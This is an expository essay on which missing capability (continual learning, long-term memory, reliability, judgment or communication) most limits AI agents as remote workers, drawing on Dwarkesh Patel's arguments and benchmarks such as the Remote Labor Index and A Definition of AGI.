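# Which missing capability most limits AI agents as remote workers

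## What it means for one capability to limit an AI remote worker

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. A remote worker is someone who can do their whole job through a computer. Such jobs need no physical presence, so they seem like the natural ones for agents to take over. By late 2026, agents could finish some long technical projects, but they still failed most of the freelance commissions researchers tested them on and rarely replaced a whole employee. People disagree about why, and have blamed an inability to learn on the job, a lack of long-term memory, errors that build up over long tasks, poor judgment and taste, and poor communication.

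In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said of OpenAI's GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor" (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. AI solved one of them in 88 hours that autumn, and Patel gave the speed of such progress as a reason to expect superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). About 43,500 Americans held video editing jobs in 2024, at a median wage of roughly $34 an hour, according to *Film and Video Editors*, an occupational profile on the US Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine.

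So the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Patel thinks this is because AI does best on well-scoped problems whose results someone can check. A mathematician can state a problem in full at the start and a checker can confirm the proof at the end, but nobody can give an editor a complete statement of what makes a good episode. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether many jobs might stay out of AI's reach even after it solved a Millennium Prize problem. But we can know where agents are weak without knowing which ability they lack there.

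### From agent to employee

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop. A person gives the model a goal, and the model writes out an action, such as a command to trim a video file. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next action. In tests that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran in 2026, the scaffold also let agents use graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center, describes giving each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including video editors, and up to 24 hours per project. During a run, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed. The model can take into account only what fits in its context window,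 the text and images available to it at one time.

Some people mean more than this by "agent". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has in mind something "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". Willison noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that his own preferred definition was different. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had described such an employee as a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. It would go through onboarding like a new hire, message colleagues, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner expected that employers would have to do a lot of tedious work to rebuild their workflows around weaker models, while a drop-in worker could do the job without those changes.

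A job involves more than making its main product. According to O*NET OnLine, a film or video editor reviews footage sequence by sequence, picks the most effective shots, trims and orders them, adds music and sound effects, and watches the result to see what needs correcting. The editor also confers with producers and directors about the approach. All the editors surveyed used e-mail every day, 58% reported constant contact with others, and 68% rated work in a team as extremely important. Most (92%) also talked with people face to face every day, so the typical American editor is not fully remote. A remote editor has the same conversations by call and message.

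AI substitutes for a worker when it does the job in their place, and assists when the person still does the job with its help. An agent that finds clips, writes captions and cleans up the sound might halve a podcast editor's hours, but the podcast would still need an editor. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel (2025) said that Claude 4 Opus, then a leading model, could rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, but that he still hired a person to do it because the model would not improve over time or learn his preferences. The distinction also matters when interpreting benchmarks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on real freelance projects, discusses an earlier test where models came near human parity on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search. The paper treats that result as a sign of how much AI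 could help workers, but says it does not measure whether an agent can carry a project from brief to delivery.

### Five candidate capabilities

Suppose a podcast gives an agent the editor's job for a month, with one long interview to cut each week.

Long-term memory is the ability to store facts and experiences and recall them in later sessions. In the first week, the host mentions that the sponsor's message belongs after the opening question and that the camera should stay on a guest who is close to tears. The host would have to repeat both instructions every week to an agent without long-term memory.

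Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience in use, so that the hundredth job goes better than the first. An agent can have memory without it. With perfect notes, it could recall that the host disliked the last three endings and still produce a fourth bad one. Patel said his human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what resonates with the audience. His test for an AI editor was whether, after six months, it would understand his preferences, the channel and its viewers as well as a person would. A December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) makes the same point with a different job, looking at laboratory slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought this missed that workers are valuable because their employers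 do not have to build a training pipeline for every small part of the job.

Long-horizon reliability is the chance of completing a task of many dependent steps without leaving an error uncorrected. Cutting a two-hour interview from three cameras can take hundreds of steps. If the sound from one camera drifts out of sync early on and the agent misses it, every later cut to that camera has the same fault. The definition is limited to uncorrected errors because human editors make mistakes too, and they catch many of them when they watch the cut through.

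By the third week the agent might deliver a clean file of the right length and format that the host finds dull. Judgment is choosing well when no quick, clear check can show which choice is right. Taste is judgment about quality, such as recognizing that work meets the brief but falls below a professional standard. An editor uses taste to choose between a fluent answer and a halting one that reveals more about the guest. Mazeika and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to grade freelance work with detailed checklists. A design could satisfy the checklist and still fail professional standards, so they asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead.

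Communication is finding out what other people want and telling them what they need to know. In the last week, the host writes "make this one punchier", which could mean shorter, faster, louder or funnier. A good editor asks which the host means, or sends a one-minute sample before editing the rest.

These capabilities overlap. Knowing when a question is worth the client's time takes judgment, and learning requires some memory of what happened before. The list is also unofficial. A programmer's similar list, in Second Thoughts' *I’m a Senior Software Engineer*, includes memory, judgment and taste, but also exploration, puzzle-solving, clarity of thought and theory of mind (understanding what other people know and want). In August 2025, the same blog's *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* was less sure, calling memory, continuous learning and judgment debatable candidates: "I dunno what's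 missing, but something is".

### What makes a constraint binding

Agents may well be deficient in all five capabilities, so a list of deficiencies does not show which one matters most. Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. Such a country may have high taxes, bad roads, weak courts and costly credit, and its government cannot fix everything. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises reformers to look for the most binding constraint, the one whose relaxation would bring the largest gain. This may not be the country's largest fault. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily, for example, but abolishing the tax might do almost nothing for growth because the economy has enough savings and lacks demand for investment.

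For agents, the binding constraint is the capability whose improvement, with the others unchanged, would most raise the amount of work an agent can take over. Let $W(c_1, \dots, c_5)$ stand for that amount of work when the five capabilities have levels $c_1$ to $c_5$. The gain from improving memory alone, if memory is $c_1$, is

$$W(c_1 + \Delta_1, c_2, \dots, c_5) - W(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_5),$$

and the binding constraint is the capability with the largest such gain. The awkward part is $\Delta$. Memory and taste have no common unit, so nobody can say what an equal improvement in both would be. One workable convention is to raise each capability in turn to the level of a competent professional. Someone who had smaller steps in mind, such as what AI companies could achieve in a year, might reach a different answer from the same facts.

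This count can differ greatly from a count of failures. In an invented example, clients give an agent 100 video editing commissions and accept 10. Of the 90 videos they reject, 60 look amateurish, and 50 of those also contain a technical error that the agent didn't catch. The other 30 look professional but aren't what the client wanted, because the agent guessed at an unclear brief. If the agent had a professional's taste, clients would accept 10 more videos. If it had a professional's reliability instead, they would accept no more, because the 50 videos would still look amateurish once the errors were fixed. If it communicated better, they would accept 30 more. Communication is therefore the binding constraint, even though twice as many videos suffered from poor taste.

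Taste and reliability together would win 60, a gain that nobody could predict from their separate gains of 10 and zero. Hausmann and colleagues include a term for such interactions in their equation for the gain from a reform, but they recommend going by the direct effects because the interactions are so hard to work out in advance. That advice suits agents less well if most failed jobs have several things wrong with them.

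### Why visible failures can mislead

A failure rarely shows which capability the agent lacked. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, some agents delivered a video of about 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The client can see that the work is unfinished, but not whether the agent neglected to check the file, wrongly judged that a sample would do, or had a tool that could generate only short clips. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to verify their own work and fix mistakes, but that inability could itself come from poor reliability, taste or visual perception.

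A good-looking result can also hide a failure. One project in the Center for AI Safety's tests called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have misidentified the problem or missed it. Some limits leave no failed work to inspect. For example, a client who expects an agent to forget everything by next week will hire a person instead.

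An agent may also fail for a reason outside the five, which is that it cannot operate a computer well enough. The Center for AI Safety lists skilled use of professional applications among agents' weakest areas. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 matched the human professional on 0.8% of projects when it worked through a graphical desktop and on 1.7% when it worked through typed commands. With 240 projects, that is about two successes against four, so the comparison is weak evidence. Even so, an agent that cannot play back the video it has edited will seem to lack taste, and one that cannot find the export menu will seem unreliable. Nearly all remote work requires competence with software, so a failure is evidence about memory, learning, reliability, judgment or communication only after poor software skills have been ruled out as the cause.

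The limiting capability can also differ by occupation. In response to Patel's June 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that while learning was plausibly the limit for podcast work, something else limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, agents at that time could not match a person given three hours, which Greenblatt attributed to their being bad at acting as agents or simply confused. The answer for remote work as a whole therefore depends on how much of it resembles podcast editing and how much resembles software engineering.

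The most limiting capability can also change over time, because when it improves enough, some other shortcoming becomes the main limit. When Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, GPT-4 could reason coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes before it got stuck, so sustained thought was a plausible candidate for the main limit. It is a much weaker candidate now that AI has worked on a Millennium Prize problem for 88 hours.

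Three kinds of evidence help identify which missing capability limits agents most now. In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test by Mazeika and colleagues, people compare agents' work on 240 freelance projects with the original professional's. By July 2026 the best agent had an automation rate of 15.8%, meaning that its work was at least as good as the professional's on that share of projects. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It suits coding better than the varied work in the RLI. A capability profile scores a model separately on abilities such as knowledge, memory and vision. The profile is often jagged, with scores far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

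## The case that agents fail because they cannot learn on the job

By June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short jobs with text going in and text coming out, which language models ought to be good at, and Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, rated them five out of ten. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which for Patel means something like AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.)

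A new employee might also start at five out of ten, but would get better by building up context, working out why things failed and picking up small efficiencies with practice. Patel thinks this ability to improve makes people useful more than raw intelligence does. He could rewrite a model's instructions as often as he liked, but this never produced anything close to the same improvement. He compares it to a music teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never played a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

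Models do respond to correction within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model that its version was no good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. Summaries didn't solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would summarize a long session and then undo an optimization that Patel and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

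Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that companies would automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought that if progress stalled, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

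### What Patel has changed and what he has kept

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cited AI companies' spending as support for his diagnosis. The companies were paying contractors to build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward an AI for succeeding at things like using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel called this "pre-baking" skills. He argued that pre-baking is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

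This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects good learners in three years still wants something to sell before then. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach a model to use a browser once instead of having every copy learn separately. His better point is that no AI company can teach in advance all the skills specific to individual workplaces, such as recognizing cells on slides prepared in one laboratory's own way. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

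In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why agents had improved much more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. He answered that good training tasks have to be "grindable" as well as checkable. To train a model to add a feature to a program, a company can make a thousand identical copies of the program and let a thousand agents try. It is also easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, but a company can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. It can build imitations of common websites instead, and Patel thinks this may soon solve computer use. But nobody can build such an imitation of an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may take years and nobody can replay events to find out which decision mattered.

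A podcast editor has a small version of this problem. Each episode comes out once, and if it does badly, the cause might be the opening, the guest or the news that day. Getting better at such a job requires learning a lot from a few unclear results.

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers could work out the algorithm for AGI while lacking learning abilities that children have. In November 2026, he changed his forecast, and he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects this because AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at. Researchers can measure whether an idea works, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lot of progress comes from persistently combining existing ideas.

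Patel has not changed his mind about ordinary jobs. In his replies to critics later that month, he said he had argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities hold back models' productivity, and that models were still worse than people at almost everything. The two views are compatible if AI can do excellent research while still learning slowly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes how that could happen. When AI first matches people at AI research, large numbers of fast copies may make up for weaker generalization and less learning from each example. Patel could then be right about why agents make poor video editors today, even if better agents arrive by 2030.

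### Why a model loses what it learned

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has a compact way to write down what learning means for an agent. Let $\theta_n$ be the model's weights after $n$ rounds of learning, $s_n$ everything that the scaffold stores outside the weights, such as notes, and $e_n$ the latest experience. Learning is then a rule $U_n$ that turns these into new weights and new stored material:

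$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

In most current agents, $\theta$ stays the same and only $s$ changes. During a session the model also has the conversation in its context window, so a correction in the first paragraph can influence the fifth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it works quickly, sometimes from a single example. When the session ends, the agent keeps only what the scaffold has saved.

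If a new employee takes six months to become useful, an agent might run one unending session and keep six months of work in its context window, but Patel doubts that this can scale. Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. An hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so at that rate an hour of raw footage would need 320 gigabytes. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doesn't think memory size is the fundamental obstacle. He also thinks that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, which a complete record doesn't do.

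The alternative is to change the weights, but one user's sessions contain too few examples for that. Each training step makes a good answer only slightly more likely, so a model needs a great many steps to acquire a skill. The coding tool Cursor does update its autocomplete model from use, training it to predict which suggested edits programmers will accept. But that model has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, while a podcast host might give an editor a few dozen comments in a month.

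The comments are also hard to interpret. "I didn't like the ending" could be about the music, the length or the last line. If the host instead gives one thumbs-up for a week's work, training on that signal alone will reinforce the week's mistakes along with everything else.

Training on clear feedback can also do damage, because a neural network stores what it knows in weights that many skills share, and changing them for a new task can ruin old skills. Researchers showed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Brains seem to avoid it partly by dividing the work, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, and some evidence suggests that larger models forget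 more.

Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old training data with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA handles small updates well but not large changes of skill. Patel is more interested in on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights so that its prediction of each token moves closer to the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token and needs no outside checker. But it can only preserve what the teacher worked out during the session, so if the model drew the wrong lesson from the host's comments, training would make that lesson permanent.

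### How much more data models need than people

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, whereas companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is towards the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times.

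People also see and hear things other than words. Patel thinks counting this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could cut the gap to a factor of thousands or hundreds. But he argues that blind and deaf people receive much less of this data and have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, may be much larger than any current model. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. It predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of weights $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

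$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is error that no model can avoid, $\alpha$ is about 0.34 and $\beta$ about 0.28. A developer who divides a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data ends up with $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so it could reach the same error with a smaller number of tokens, $D'$:

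$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5.$$

So even infinite size would reduce the data a model needs by less than a factor of ten, which is far from enough to close the gap, at least for models that follow this law.

These figures compare a lifetime of learning with training from scratch. An employer cares more about how many examples an already educated worker needs to learn the next skill. Patel's evidence on this is less exact but more relevant. A programmer can pick up a new language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill and may have a model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

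Inefficient training matters little for skills that many employers want, because a company can train a model on bookkeeping once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. It is a problem when only one employer needs the skill and only a few examples of it exist. Patel doesn't have a figure for how much white-collar work is like this, which he says is a question more about jobs than about AI.

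### Others who share the diagnosis

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models. According to Transformer, he thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving the problem.

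In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system whose weights never change in use. He and Javed, a former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, around what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in. For a remote worker, that part would be a particular company with its own customers and habits.

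Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure would give every weight its own learning speed, so that a new example barely changes most of them, and would keep trying out new random units in the network. Javed thinks developers couldn't add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Patel is more hopeful about existing models. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves, distill what it learned into the base model. If Javed is right, the base model will start forgetting earlier learning as these updates accumulate.

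### Replies to Patel

The Remote Labor Index offers some support for Ryan Greenblatt's point that on most useful tasks, agents fail for some other reason before their inability to learn matters. Even the best agent fails most of the index's freelance projects. These are one-off commissions, so the failures can't be due to forgetting a client's earlier feedback. The agent may lack skills that the human freelancer built up over years, but its developer could in principle have trained those in advance. This is a good reason to doubt Patel's diagnosis for freelance work, but much weaker evidence about permanent jobs, where employers expect a new hire to do badly in the first month.

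Greenblatt mainly disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike the way people learn. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but he saw both as differences of degree, and models are improving at both. He thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

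That was a judgment, not an experiment. It is most convincing for transcripts, since a podcast with a long archive has both the raw transcripts and the versions its editors corrected. It is less convincing for an editor's whole job, which includes many small tasks with few examples of each. Patel writes in his December essay that building a training pipeline for each task would cost more than it was worth. Greenblatt answers that an AI could run the training itself. They disagree mainly about whether AI can make such pipelines cheap enough for tasks that only one employer needs.

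Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up too early. If a model improves after seeing a few paragraphs of Patel's writing, Patel could start every session with a good collection of them. The saxophone comparison also leaves out some of a model's advantages, such as instructions hundreds of thousands of tokens long, the ability to write its own tools, and any number of attempts from exactly the same starting point. Companies also spend far more on training people than on adapting a model, since many new employees don't pay for themselves for years. The argument that Patel could have tried harder is fair, and researchers have since tested whether notes and examples can substitute for learning.

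Mowshowitz also argued that the lack of continual learning would not stop AI from transforming the economy, because companies would rebuild their work around what models can do. Even if he is right, Patel's claim about AI replacing workers in existing jobs could still be true.

Patel has moved towards his critics on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz would have bet against both his 2028 and 2032 dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected superhuman AI programmers to speed up the research. Patel made much the same argument in November 2026. An AI that matched the best experts in every field by 2030 would presumably also learn on the job, which largely contradicts his 2032 forecast.

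### What laboratories had achieved by late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, but in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27 that year, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni still described language models as "largely static" after deployment.

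In November 2025, Google researchers published Nested Learning, a design in which some layers of a model change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The first model of this kind, Hope, had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model.

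*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) added a rest phase with two steps. The model first distills what its fast-changing weights have learned into its slower-changing ones. It then "dreams", generating practice data and training on it. Hope did better than other continual learning methods at classifying text as new categories kept arriving. This is real progress against forgetting, but it is still far from learning a client's preferences.

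Other companies are trying to sell something closer to Patel's idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram, a start-up, want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as an employee of several years would. Cursor already updates models based on how people use them, but all users share the same updated models.

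Most tests of learning in 2026 used agents with fixed weights. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and later assignments build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. But an agent can fail an assignment because it lacks professional skill, and it then never reaches the later assignments where learning would help.

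Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated learning from existing ability. They ran each system on a series of related problems twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting fresh each time. If the average scores are $\bar r^{\text{sf}}$ with experience and $\bar r^{\text{sl}}$ without it, and the highest possible score is $r_{\max}$, the gain from learning is

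$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}.$$

In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has cryptic table names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works out the names and formats early can answer later questions with far fewer searches. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

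The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain across six such domains. A person might not reach 100% either, since that would take a perfect score. Still, the result supports Patel's premise that models learn poorly from experience, and the comparison factors out their general ability. Part of the problem was that agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. A better memory would only have helped them hold on to that belief.

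## The case that agents fail because they lack long-term memory

Some of Patel's complaints about language models are really about forgetting. Claude Code undid an optimization because a summary had left out the reason for it. An agent with this problem may only need to keep what it already knows, rather than get better with practice.

An assistant who forgets every conversation can't hold most jobs, however capable they are within each one. Suppose a podcast host spends 20 minutes telling a new editor how the show works, and each week after that adds five minutes of instructions, such as a sponsor's new wording or a guest's request to leave out a story. In the 50th week, the host would spend five minutes instructing an editor who remembers everything, but 20 + 49 × 5 = 265 minutes, or almost four and a half hours, instructing one who forgets everything between episodes. The host could write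 everything down for the editor to read each week, but those notes would be another form of memory.

Another argument is that memory might be the only important capability agents lack. Much of what a second-year employee knows and a new one doesn't is plain fact, such as who approves invoices, which client hates phone calls and why the company dropped its old logo. Developers can't train a model on these facts in advance, because they are private and many are newer than the model. But if developers can supply the general skills, and the rest is mostly facts, then an agent that remembered them would be close to a real employee. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing capability in August 2025, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said of the planned GPT-6, "People want memory."

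### How "A Definition of AGI" scores a model

The main numerical evidence for this diagnosis comes from a test in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) that is based on human intelligence tests. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Mantas Mazeika, who also led the work on the Remote Labor Index.

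Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores tended to rise and fall together. Scores that do so suggest a shared broad ability, such as visual processing, which includes narrower ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one ten points out of 100.

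They then adapted human tests for machines and set a standard for each, often the score of a typical person. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. A model takes the test once with pictures and once with the pictures described in words. On each version, it gets one point for beating the median person or two for reaching the 90th percentile.

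Giving models the same puzzles in words and in pictures helps explain why they fail. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on the verbal version, where they beat most people. The models could evidently work out the rules, so they probably struggled with the pictures because of poor perception. It is rarely this easy to tell why an agent failed a freelance project.

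| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

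GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but both scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues called storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to AGI.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a September review of the evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but this would not raise its total here, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and new models can gain points only where GPT-5 was weak.

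### What the memory test involves

To test storage, evaluators show a model something, give it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then start a new session and ask about what they first showed it. They turn off external tools such as internet search.

Four of the ten points are for associative memory, which links previously unrelated things. For example, the model might hear several named voices and later have to identify the speakers. It might learn that a user wants the Oxford comma and signs e-mails to colleagues differently from e-mails to a partner, and have to follow these preferences a week later without a reminder. Or it might learn a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset and have to carry it out when someone asks.

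Meaningful memory is worth three points and covers the gist of events. After reading a new 3,000-word story, the model has to remember the characters' motives and the main conflict, but not the exact sentences. It also has to recall which of two subjects a user mentioned first. Verbatim memory, worth the last three points, covers exact details such as a phone number, a circuit diagram or a list of 10 to 20 words. For the word list, the model has to recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers have to be on the list.

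A remote worker uses all of these and at least one other kind, prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when the right moment comes. An assistant needs it to send an invoice once the client approves the work. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate test for it, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes it in a similar list of abilities.

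GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because neither their weights nor their context window carries anything over from one session to the next. Suppose a model reads a story in session $h$ and gets a question $q$ about it in a later session. With fixed weights $\theta$ and no notes, the probability that it gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q, h) = P_\theta(a \mid q).$$

The story no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the model answers exactly as if it had never read the story. It may sometimes guess correctly, but greater intelligence won't help it remember. We therefore predict that any 2026 model with fixed weights would also score about zero under these rules, even if it could prove famous theorems.

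### How storage differs from retrieval and working memory

The names of the three memory components can be misleading. "Long-term memory retrieval" tests how well a model uses knowledge it gained in training, rather than whether it can find last week's instructions. Six of its ten points are for fluency, such as naming many uses for a pencil in a minute. The other four are for not making things up. To earn those, a model has to give false answers to less than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. A model can therefore score well on retrieval without storing anything new after training.

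Working memory holds and changes information during a task. In one test, a model starts with the numbers 10, 20 and 30, adds 40 to the list and reverses it. In other tests, it must remember a room's layout or answer questions about a film up to three hours long. GPT-5 earned full marks for text but only one of four points for visual working memory and none for sound.

A video editor needs retrieval to recall what a jump cut is, working memory to keep the last few shots in mind while choosing the next, and storage to remember that the host disliked last week's music. GPT-5 would have had trouble with retrieval and working memory as well as storage, and its visual reasoning score was zero. The profile therefore doesn't show that problems with storage alone made it a bad editor.

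### Memory without learning, and learning without memory

Suppose an agent editing a podcast has perfect notes on every complaint the host has made, but still produces a fourth bad ending. It remembers the complaints but hasn't learned from them, either because it hasn't worked out what they have in common or because it can't see the same fault in a new ending.

A system can also learn from experience without being able to recall specific events. Cursor's autocomplete model learns from programmers' choices, but it can't tell a programmer which suggestion they rejected last Tuesday. Burnell and colleagues point out that in people, too, learning a skill through practice can occur independently of learning facts.

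The authors list learning and memory as separate abilities and describe how each fails. Learning fails when a system can recall what it already knows but doesn't update that knowledge when it should, and memory fails when the system learns something and later loses it. The authors also accept that the two may be hard to separate in practice. An agent that repeats a mistake may have forgotten the correction, or may remember it but not see that it applies.

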